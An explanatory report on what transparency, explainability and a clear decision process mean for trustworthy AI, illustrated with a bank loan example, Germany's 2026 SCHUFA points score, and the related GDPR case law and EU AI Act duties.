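# Transparency, explainability and a clear decision process as conditions for trustworthy AI

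## What the three aspects mean and how they relate to trust

Banks, employers, public agencies and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide on loans, jobs, benefits and treatment. Many governments, standards bodies and researchers hold that such a system deserves trust only if it meets three conditions. Transparency means that people who need information about the system receive it. Explainability means that those people can understand why the system behaved as it did. A clear decision process means that a person can follow how the whole decision was made, including what staff and fixed rules contributed.

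Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of €8,000 and the bank refuses. A computer program used her income, debts and payment history to estimate a 12% chance that she would fail to repay. The bank's policy is to reject anyone above 10%. A clerk opened the file, saw no reason for an exception and sent the refusal letter.

She could ask about the system the bank used: who built it, what data went into it, and how often it is wrong about people like her. The bank could answer with the same fact sheet for every customer. If she asked why the estimate was 12% and not 6%, she would need an answer about her own file, for example that two late payments last year account for half of the figure. She could also ask how the refusal came about. Even a flawless account of how the program got from her file to 12% would not show that someone at the bank chose 10% as the limit, that the clerk could have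 made an exception but did not, or that the late payments may have belonged to another customer with the same name.

The example depends on the difference between a model and a system. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines a model as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something, and an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts or recommendations for goals that humans have set. In the bank, the model is the fitted formula that turns a file into 12%. From here on, "AI system" means the model together with its data, the 10% limit, the screen on which the clerk reads the figure, and the clerk. This is wider than the ISO/IEC definition, which covers only the engineered part, because the applicant can lose her loan through a fault in any of these components. The ISO/IEC standard on transparency (12792,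 2025) also covers the system and the model in separate parts, since one general-purpose model can be part of several systems with different uses.

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The applicant is the affected person.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Either can exist without the other, since people sometimes trust a fraud or doubt an honest stranger.

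ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". Here, "expectations" means those that people are justified in having, since a loan applicant may expect the bank to lend to everybody. The word "verifiable" connects trustworthiness to the three aspects, because even a perfectly reliable system does not yet meet the definition if nobody can check it. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines trust separately. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page that collects definitions from the committee's AI standards, describes trust as the confidence of a user or other stakeholder that a product will behave as intended, without requiring that confidence to be correct.

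The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from those who do not, rather than to trust more in general. To do this, they need evidence they can judge. Alon Jacovi and colleagues made a related point about AI in 2021. They called a person's trust in a system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when something else does, such as a friendly interface.

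Suppose the bank adds a warm, fluent paragraph of reasons to every refusal letter, and a survey finds that customers trust it more. If the bank then switches to a much worse model but keeps the paragraph, and trust stays the same, that trust never depended on the model's quality, and customers are worse off for having it. For staff who work with the system, the corresponding goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A clerk who accepts every figure has a lot of trust in the system but does not rely on it appropriately.

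*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that researchers often conflate trust, an attitude people hold, with trustworthiness, a property of the system, when they measure them. Questionnaires and counts of how often people follow a system's advice measure trust, while error rates measure something about the system. So a finding that some feature "increases trustworthiness" may mean only that the participants liked the system better. The theory of how the two relate remains underdeveloped, and 34 of the 43 papers made no explicit attempt at verification or validation.

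Mehrotra and colleagues also describe a disagreement about where trustworthiness comes from. Some papers derive it from openness, others from demonstrated reliability, regardless of how the system works internally. These positions overlap, because demonstrating reliability requires letting someone see the evidence. A bank that publishes audited error rates but keeps its formula secret is still open about its performance. Among the characteristics of trustworthiness that the review tracked, transparency came up most, in 21 papers, compared with 12 for explainability and 3 for reliability. These counts reflect how often researchers discuss each characteristic and do not establish which matters most.

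*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives transparency a supporting role. Of seven groups of characteristics, NIST calls only validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and it adds that the seven rarely all apply in every setting. Transparency relates to all the others, but a transparent system can still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair. If the bank published every detail of a model that overstates the risk of lending to young people, the model would be transparent but still unfair. NIST points out that it is hard to find out whether an opaque system has these faults, so on this view transparency is a means of checking for them.

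That is in tension with NIST's statement in the same passage that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system" by promoting understanding. If transparency lets people discover that a system is inaccurate, their confidence should fall. The same tension appears in ISO/IEC TS 6254, which lists both finding the causes of an incorrect decision and "strengthening the confidence in the system" as objectives of explainability. A deployer can count on achieving both objectives only if the system is good.

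### The main definitions

According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. NIST treats them as separate characteristics that support each other. In the loan example, the applicant can learn what happened from a log entry showing that the program ran on a certain day with certain data. She can learn how from a description of the formula. To learn why, she needs to hear that 12% means roughly 12 failures among 100 such borrowers, and that the late payments pushed her figure up.

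In practice, the how and the why are hard to separate. NIST's remedy for poor interpretability is to tell people why a system made a particular prediction, which most researchers would call an explanation. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK, criticises NIST's framework for giving only a coarse overview of the terminology, without specific requirements for different users and contexts. NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may change.

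ISO/IEC has changed its definition of explainability. In standard 22989, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces it, explainability meant that a system could express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. TS 6254 instead defines it as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A printed list of factors could satisfy the older definition, but the newer one depends on the audience, so the same system can be explainable to a bank's statisticians and not to its applicants.

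The definition of transparency changed in a similar way. Under the 2022 definition, appropriate information had to be available to stakeholders. Under TS 6254, someone has to communicate it to them, so a document on a web page that nobody visits would meet only the earlier definition. ISO/IEC has not settled the question, though. Its standard 12792, published two months after TS 6254, returns to availability in the main text, while the introduction refers to stakeholders who "receive relevant information". All the versions qualify the duty to inform with a word such as "appropriate" or "relevant", because some disclosures would breach privacy, security or confidentiality.

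Two other official texts put more weight on what the affected person can do. According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI linked explainability, traceability and communication to transparency. Traceability concerns records of the data and steps behind a decision. Communication concerns telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, combines transparency and explainability in principle 1.3 of its recommendation on AI. Under that principle, as quoted in the same paper, people affected by an outcome should be able to understand it, and those harmed by it should be able to challenge it using plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind it. An explanation that the applicant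 understands but cannot use to contest the refusal does not meet that standard.

Machine-learning researchers often mean something else by transparency, namely a quality of the model itself. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three senses in 2018, which *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) sets out:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the model by hand and arrive at its output. The education paper's example is an early warning system whose user can trace how much weight physics knowledge carries.
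- Decomposability: each component of the model has an explanation of its own. In a bank's points table, "two late payments, minus 40 points" is such a component.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning algorithm that produced the model. A bank's engineers may understand the training procedure thoroughly and still be unable to follow the formula that came out of it.

Simulatability is a modest standard. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), which collects definitions from many fields, includes the remark that simulatability is a "remarkably flat and functional" idea of understanding. A clerk who can reproduce the score by hand may not know why late payments lower it by 40 points rather than 20.

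| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | Information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | The meaning of an output, given what the system is for |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Appropriate information is available to stakeholders | The system can express the important factors behind its results | No separate definition |
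| ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025 | Appropriate information gets communicated to stakeholders | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the behaviour | Falls under explainability; "intrinsic interpretability" is a readable model |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Comprises traceability, explainability and communication | An element of transparency | No separate element |
| OECD principle 1.3 | Responsible disclosure about AI systems | Affected people can understand an outcome and challenge it | Not mentioned |
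| Lipton, 2018 | Simulatability, decomposability or algorithmic transparency of the model | Outside the three senses | Outside the three senses |

### Where the definitions conflict

"Interpretability" causes the most confusion because its definition varies. NIST uses it to refer to the meaning of an output, and *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act, uses it in much the same way. Many machine-learning researchers use it to mean that a person can understand the model itself. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) follows this second usage and calls a system interpretable if a reasonably skilled user can understand its output, and how it follows from the input, without any explanation from the system. The paper calls a system explainable if it automatically generates an explanation along with its output. Other researchers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as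 synonyms.

The same system can meet some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose the bank replaces its program with a one-page points table that any clerk can add up, but keeps the table secret. The model is transparent in Lipton's sense. It is not transparent to customers in the ISO/IEC sense, because they receive no information about it. By the definitions in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, it is interpretable but not explainable until someone adds software that reports which points counted. Under TS 6254, it is already explainable to the clerk, because ISO/IEC counts methods that enable people to interpret a system as well as methods that produce explanations. Under NIST's definition, it would not be interpretable if nobody had told the clerk what a total of 412 points means for a borrower. A bank's promise of "a transparent and interpretable model" therefore means very little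 unless the bank says which definitions it is using.

The sources also disagree about which term includes the others. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, puts explainability, interpretability and disclosure under transparency. In TS 6254, ISO/IEC makes explainability the umbrella term, leaves transparency outside it, and acknowledges that some circles call explainability interpretability. Yet the British standards body BSI, in *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), announced the same specification under the title *Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent*. The engineering association IEEE, in a definition quoted in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, considers a system transparent if people can discover how and why it made a particular decision. This definition covers both the "how" and the "why" that NIST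 assigns to explainability and interpretability.

Academic surveys are similarly divided over what transparency means. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) uses the term for a model that a human can understand on its own, while *Trustworthy AI* (2021) uses it for disclosure about a system's entire lifecycle. Lawyers tend to use it in the sense of disclosure. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* observes that they usually treat publishing source code as a matter of transparency and connect it only indirectly with explainability, since few laypeople can read code. Specialists also confuse the terms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* credited Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim with a definition of explainability, but a later correction points out that they were defining interpretability.

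### The decision process has no agreed name

No standard term covers the whole route from the applicant's file to the refusal. ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses "decision process" more narrowly, for the steps and criteria by which an AI system analyses an input and chooses a "decision", which is whatever the system produces to fulfil its task. If the program's task is to estimate risk, the decision is the 12%, and the decision process ends before the clerk opens the file.

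Several official definitions come closer to the idea of a clear decision process. NIST extends transparency to how and when deployer and end-user decisions were made "and by whom". The EU expert group's concept of traceability covers the records needed to reconstruct how a decision was reached. ISO/IEC 12792 relates a separate concept, organisational transparency, to how an organisation communicates its activities and decisions, such as the bank's choice of a 10% limit. The closest wording comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, when people play a meaningful part in a decision, the organisation has to make clear to the affected individual how and why those people reached their judgement with the help of an AI output.

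Clarity of the decision process means that a person can follow how data, model output, rules, cut-offs and human judgement together led to the outcome. It has its own name here because official documents spread it over many headings, so a deployer who works through a checklist for transparency and explainability can easily miss it.

### Terms used from here on

Transparency means that appropriate information about the system reaches the people who need it, which follows the stricter ISO/IEC wording. Explainability means that a given audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. "Interpretability" on its own is too ambiguous to be useful, so this report uses only the phrase "interpretable model", meaning a model simple enough in form that a person can follow its calculation directly. A deployer can choose such a model at the design stage.

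A model is opaque when a person cannot follow its calculation, either because it is too complex or because it is secret. ISO/IEC calls the first kind an "opaque box" and the second a "closed box", and gives "black box" as an alternative name for both. Publishing a secret points table is enough to let people follow it, but publication does little for a model with millions of parameters, which ISO/IEC does not usually regard as intelligible even to someone with full access.

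With an opaque model, people usually depend on an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method produces once the model has given its output. (The ISO/IEC term "post hoc explanation" also covers analyses of readable models.) One common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, for instance six of the applicant's twelve percentage points to her late payments. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Without the late payments, for example, the estimate would have been 6% and the bank would have lent. Language models also write out reasoning before their answer, called the chain of thought, which looks like an explanation.

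Any explanation can be wrong about the system it describes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. It is stricter than what ISO/IEC calls behavioural accuracy, which requires only that the explanation lead to the same results as the system. ISO/IEC does not require faithfulness. Under TS 6254, an explanation may express a rationale, meaning the information on which the system based its decision, or a justification, meaning information that would be sufficient for the decision whether or not the system used it. For end users, the specification allows an explanation to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

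The difference can harm the applicant. Suppose the bank tells her that her debts are too high. She understands this reason at once, and debts like hers might well justify a refusal. But if the estimate depended mainly on her late payments, she could spend a year paying off her debts, apply again, and get almost the same estimate.

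## Why one aspect does not replace the others: the German credit score of 2026

Even if the letter had been faithful, the applicant would not have learned how often the bank's program is wrong or who chose the 10% limit. A decision can go wrong because of the model, the data, the rules around the model or the staff, and no single aspect lets people check all four. This is the argument for wanting all three aspects, and it is easiest to test by removing one at a time.

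Suppose the bank truthfully explains every refusal and shows each applicant every step from her file to the letter, but publishes nothing about the program in general. A refused applicant knows why her estimate is 12% and what the limit is, but not that the bank fitted the formula to customers from fifteen years ago, or that the formula overstates the risk of lending to people under 30. An auditor with a thousand such letters could not find this out either, because the letters do not show who would have repaid.

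An employer might have the opposite problem. It publishes the error rates of its hiring software, names the supplier and keeps a record of every step. The record shows that the software gave a candidate 58 points, the cut-off was 60 and a recruiter confirmed the rejection, but nobody can say why he got 58. If the software misread his graduation date, he has no way of knowing, and the recruiter has no grounds for overruling the score. An auditor could still measure whether women get lower scores than men, but would struggle to find the cause.

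A housing office could publish its points table and show each family how its points add up, without mentioning that managers hold back some flats for urgent cases. A family with 80 points would then be unable to find out why a family with 70 moved in first. The SAFE Finance Blog recounts a similar case in Austria, where a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of a low credit score, and the credit agency then showed her an excellent one.

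Proven reliability may well make much of this unnecessary for a regulator deciding whether to permit a system. People take medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work, and a regulator might rely on audited error rates in the same way. Those rates are not enough for someone whose file the bank has mixed up with a stranger's, since a system that is right 95 times in 100 can still be wrong about her.

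The three aspects still overlap, because a bank cannot explain a refusal without passing on some information. The argument also does not imply that a spam filter needs all three.

### Twelve criteria that add up

A good recent test case is SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. Around 11,000 companies can query its data before they agree to a loan, a phone contract or a purchase on account (Jäger, 2026, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*). For years people could not work out how SCHUFA arrived at their scores. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score, which it calls "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks".

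The main change was to make the score much simpler. According to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a briefing from the law firm PwC Legal, the score now uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points. Each criterion gives a published number of points, and the score is their sum. Scores range from 100 to 999. The minimum is 100 because the criterion for payment defaults always gives at least that many points.

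The table applies the published points to an invented woman in her forties. She has had a bank account with an overdraft for 22 years and has lived at the same address for 11 years.

| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 22 years | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Old enough for the maximum | 81 |
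| Time at current address | 0–94 | 11 years | 63 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | Has none | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | One | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | Has no such loan | 61 |
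| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | Has no such loan | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee | 0–55 | Neither | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **903** |

She then forgets a phone bill. SCHUFA lets a company report the unpaid bill as a default only if she has not disputed the debt and has ignored at least two written reminders. The first reminder must be at least four weeks old, and someone must have warned her about the report. While the debt is open, she has no score, and any company that asks learns only that a default exists.

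Once she pays, her points for the first criterion drop from 264 to 100 and her total becomes 903 − 164 = 739. After a year she gets 135 points for this criterion, for a total of 774, and after two years 152, for a total of 791. SCHUFA deletes the record three years after payment, which brings her back to 903 if nothing else has changed. This assumes that no debt collector has asked SCHUFA about her, since that also lowers the score for twelve months. The influence of a settled default does decrease over time, as SCHUFA says, but 112 of the 164 lost points come back only when SCHUFA deletes the record.

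She can also calculate how a future change would affect her score. If she moved house, she would lose all 63 points for her address, more than a third of what she lost because of the default. According to SCHUFA, she would get six of them back after seven months and more with each year after that.

This is close to the best explanation a score can have. The points are an exact feature attribution, and subtracting them gives an exact counterfactual. Neither needs a separate method that might misdescribe the model, because the model is the published sum. SCHUFA also offers an explanation tool in a free online account, where people can see the data it holds on them and recalculate the score "without any statistical expertise". Many people would hesitate to call a sum of twelve numbers AI, but its simplicity makes it a useful test, because any trouble people still have with the score cannot come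 from a complicated formula.

SCHUFA replaced percentage scores with points for clarity, so the woman cannot tell from the figure 739 alone how likely SCHUFA thinks she is to default. She also cannot tell from the table how well the total predicts who will pay. Huertas reports SCHUFA's assurance that the new score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. To check, an auditor would need the results of those tests and the default rates at each level of the score, which cannot be worked out from the points.

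Publishing the criteria has not prevented mistakes about them either. Huertas's briefing, which advises financial firms on what to tell their customers, lists the consumer's age and number of credit cards among the twelve criteria, but neither is in SCHUFA's table.

### What people complained about

People went to Germany's consumer advice centres with complaints about the new score as soon as it appeared. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a qualitative study by the national federation of consumer organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband), analyses cases from March to May 2026 that advisers had written up because they were especially striking. The cases can show what kinds of trouble people had, but the federation warns that they allow no conclusion about how often such problems occur, whether among people who seek advice or in the population.

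Several people said that their score had fallen even though their finances and payment habits had not changed. One complained that the old system had moved him up a class and that his score crashed under the new one a day later. Such cases are unsurprising given SCHUFA's own figures, reported by Huertas, which show that 83% of consumers stay in the same class, 9% rise and 8% fall, most often from "excellent" to "good". SCHUFA has files on 68 million people, and 8% of them would be more than five million, but it does not calculate a score for everyone.

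People cannot use the new table to explain a fall of this kind, because they would need both formulas, and the old scores had no points table to add up. SCHUFA tells people that old and new scores are not comparable, so 98.5% does not become 985 points. That is correct, but it does not explain why someone's rating fell from excellent to good. Some people may still find out, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in October 2026 that consumers should get information about the old score when it puts a contract at risk, according to taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026).

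Contacting SCHUFA directly did not always help. One person received a general explanation but no answer to his specific questions. Another, according to the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, wrote in early April and had still heard nothing when he went to an advice centre in May. A third asked SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA said it would do so only if he paid for an official certificate, and did not tell him where its own date came from. Being able to recalculate the score is little help to him, because the calculation is correct but uses the date he disputes.

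The federation does not report whether these people had opened the explanation tool. If they had not, the information existed but never reached them, which is a failure of transparency. If they had and were still puzzled, the explanation failed, even though it is a sum of twelve numbers. SCHUFA would need to know which happened before it could fix the problem.

Other people understood the score well enough but objected to it. A man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts felt wronged by his 695 points. The table explains his score, since none of the twelve criteria concerns savings or income, but he disputes that a measure of creditworthiness should ignore them. Another man asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties, but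 it does not say how much more likely. Even if it did, the figure would describe people who move in general, and someone who moved for a better job could fairly reply that it is weak evidence about him.

A 22-year-old complained that the SCHUFA score treats ordinary circumstances of young people, such as having short contracts and not having lived anywhere for long, as risks. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in the classes "good" or "excellent" and that the new score can improve quickly. This shows that young people can get a good score, but it doesn't address the complaint, because it doesn't show that the remaining third are worse at paying their bills.

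Customers who regularly switch banks or phone providers to save money also complained of losing points. SCHUFA replies that it now counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, and that inquiries make up about 20% of the new score, down from 40% of the old score for banks. Readers can check the 20% against the published table, where the two criteria that count inquiries are worth 117 and 99 points, together just under 22% of the 999 points. No such table exists for the 40%. The 28-day rule also helps only people who compare offers within four weeks, and someone who opens three accounts over a year still gets none of the 117 points.

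### Which score the company sees

All of this applies only if the company deciding about a person uses the new score. When it came out, SCHUFA said that around 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using it, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisory authority and wait for approval before they switch, so the transition runs until the end of 2028.

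These figures count companies rather than decisions. If the largest customers make most of the inquiries, the new score may have been used in far fewer than a quarter of them. SCHUFA was evidently aware of this problem. According to the trade association BIIA, it had postponed the launch to 2026 so that enough companies would have converted before it switched on the explanation tool.

During the transition, a person can therefore add up her points correctly and arrive at a score that her bank never sees. Jäger quotes Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, who objected early on that it was unclear which score a company would use in the meantime and how that score was calculated.

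Finishing the transition will not fully resolve the problem. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA had been offering lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that lenders were requesting it about 300 times a week, and that some large customers could also obtain extra information drawn from a pool of 40 criteria. IT Finanzmagazin's trade-press comment *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) adds that the mortgage score uses different criteria and weights, and that further special models are to follow. Three hundred requests a week is very few for an agency of this size, but a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out.

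The same comment is scathing about SCHUFA but defends the banks. It argues that a bank would be doing its job badly if it judged a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan, so lenders can reasonably want other models. Its complaint is that borrowers see one score while the bank may have others that they cannot inspect. SCHUFA denies that it broke its word. It says that it never announced there would be only one score, and that the new one merely replaces six industry scores, including those for banks, telecommunications and retail. That may be accurate, but SCHUFA also told consumers that "individuals and companies see the same score for the first time". Someone applying for a mortgage could easily have taken this to include her own bank.

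According to the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, lawmakers still have to settle how consumers can find out what effect a score has on whether they get a loan or a phone contract. SCHUFA cannot answer this alone, because companies set their own limits and banks often look at income and spending as well. The EU's highest court has nevertheless held that a score can itself count as the decision if the company relies on it heavily enough. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has also had to disclose what influences its score most. A list of those influences would not include the company's limit, however.

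SCHUFA has given people a formula for recalculating their score, free access to the data that goes into it and the exact size of each effect. If the woman with 739 points applies for a phone contract and is turned down, she can work out that the forgotten bill lowered her score by 164 points and that she will have 774 in a year. To know whether it is worth applying again then, she would have to learn from the phone company which score it looked at, what minimum it requires and whether anyone there can make an exception.

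## Deciding who must be told what

The woman with 739 points has to ask both SCHUFA and the phone company about her refusal, because SCHUFA knows how it calculated her score and only the phone company knows how it used the score. Both could have predicted her questions, which follow from what she can do next: correct a wrong record, contest the refusal, or wait and apply again. Before writing notices or buying explanation software, a deployer can list who will want answers, what they will ask, and what they can do with the reply.

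### Five audiences and their questions

ISO/IEC TS 6254 sorts stakeholders by role. Its list includes developers, users, the companies that supply an AI system, auditors, authorities such as regulators, and "AI subjects", who correspond to affected persons. In 2021, Markus Langer and colleagues reviewed research on what people want from explainable AI, using a shorter list of users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Both lists separate the affected person from the user. Software designers usually try to satisfy the user, but at the bank the user is the clerk, and the affected person is the applicant, who never sees the screen.

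Q. Vera Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners in 2020 to find out what people ask about AI systems, and compiled a list of questions. Some concern the system in general: what data it learned from, what its output means, how often it is wrong and how it works. Others concern a single case: why the system produced this result, why it did not produce another, what would happen if an input changed, and what it would take to get a different result. The list is second-hand evidence, because the practitioners were describing their users' questions, and they had AI products in mind rather than refusals. None of its categories covers who set the bank's 10% limit or how an applicant can appeal, so a deployer that uses it as a checklist has to add those questions.

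For the bank, the list might look like this:

| Audience | Main question | Useful form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the estimate go wrong, and what causes it? | Test results, error rates by group, access to the data and the code |
| User (the clerk) | Should I follow this estimate or overrule it? | Main reasons and known weaknesses, on the screen before the decision |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Why did the bank refuse me, are its facts right, and what can I do now? | A short, plain letter with her data, the reasons, the limit and a contact who can change the outcome |
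| Auditor | Does the system work as the bank claims, and for everyone? | Documentation, outcomes for many customers, permission to run tests |
| Regulator | Does the bank obey the law, and who is responsible? | Records of choices, approvals and complaints, including confidential ones |

The bank needs to present the same fact in different forms to the applicant, the clerk and the auditor. An applicant who is told that two late payments raised her estimated risk of default knows which record to check. The clerk needs to know this before the letter goes out, and needs the authority to disregard a payment that belongs to somebody else. An auditor has little use for one customer's late payments and would rather know whether people with late payments actually default more often.

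Some information should go to only one audience. An applicant might reasonably ask how the bank treated people with files like hers. A full answer would reveal other customers' finances, but an auditor bound to secrecy can examine those files. Affected people also sometimes seek help with the answer they receive. Many of the Germans who were puzzled by their SCHUFA score took it to an advice centre. A letter with a short explanation at the top and the detailed figures below would have served both them and the adviser.

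An auditor may discover that the bank's formula is unfair but cannot change it, so the list should name somebody who can act on each answer. Starting from the action each person might take also keeps the list short, since people tend to want everything if a deployer asks what they would like to know. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski made the same point about rights in 2019, in a passage quoted in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations. A person with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and a person with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors affected the decision. In the EU, such rights set a minimum that a deployer must meet, whatever its own list contains.

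### What a person can demand under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any computer program that processes personal data, whether or not it is called AI. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human step in.

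When an organisation makes an automated decision about someone, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires it to give them, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to tell them what the processing means for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the same information without a request. For years lawyers argued over whether these articles gave people a right to have the individual decisions about them explained, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble.

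The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the argument in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Austrian case of the woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and said that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, refused to do so, although the company had told her nothing more.

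She challenged the city's refusal before the Vienna administrative court, which asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert said the company should also supply the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The Vienna court then asked the EU court whether the GDPR required all this.

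The EU court took a different approach from the expert and held that the woman has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company must give her a concise, easily understood explanation, however complex its calculation is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because most people could not work out from either why they were refused. The EU court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result.

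The expert's list would have suited an auditor better than a phone customer. But the ruling does not forbid a company from adding its formula to a good explanation. The court also had a complex formula in mind, whereas SCHUFA's table of twelve criteria is a formula that anyone can add up.

The word "actually" matters because the woman had received a much better assessment than the one the phone company received. The court held that she may see the profile the phone company used. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain how it arrived at that profile and why it differs from the one she was shown. The explanation must therefore be faithful, and a bank that answered an Article 15 request with a mere justification, as ISO/IEC TS 6254 permits, would break the law.

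It is harder for her to check whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give people a false explanation, and the EU court did not give her the list of other people's scores that the expert had proposed. She can check her own data through the general right of access, but she cannot test the formula herself.

If the company believes that a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the woman may see. The company can no longer make this decision alone, and a country may not make it in advance for all cases. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally ruled out access where it would endanger a trade secret. This protects people only if the authority or judge has the time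 and skill to examine a scoring model. The process can also be slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment and the EU ruling, and *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release, notes that the Vienna court still had to decide the dispute.

All of this depends on the decision being automated. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though, as the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains, the agency did not itself grant or refuse the loan. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

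A decision can still fall outside Article 22 if a clerk is involved. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that the clerk must have the training and authority to depart from the computer's proposal. But according to a widespread view, a genuine review of the individual case is enough, even if the clerk tends to trust the machine too much. The applicant in the loan example might therefore lose her GDPR explanation because a clerk spent a few minutes on her file.

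### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own lending system and uses it is both. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists one group of these, covering uses such as hiring, exam grading, public benefits, credit scoring, and pricing for life and health insurance. The entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection.

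An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of the dates:

| Article | Who informs whom | What they must tell them | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider informs deployer | What a high-risk system is for, how accurate it is, where it fails and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| 26(11) | Deployer informs affected person | That a high-risk system makes or helps to make the decision | 2 December 2027 |
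| 50 | Provider or deployer informs people who encounter AI or its output | That they are dealing with AI, or that AI made or altered the content | 2 August 2026, with a transition for marking content |
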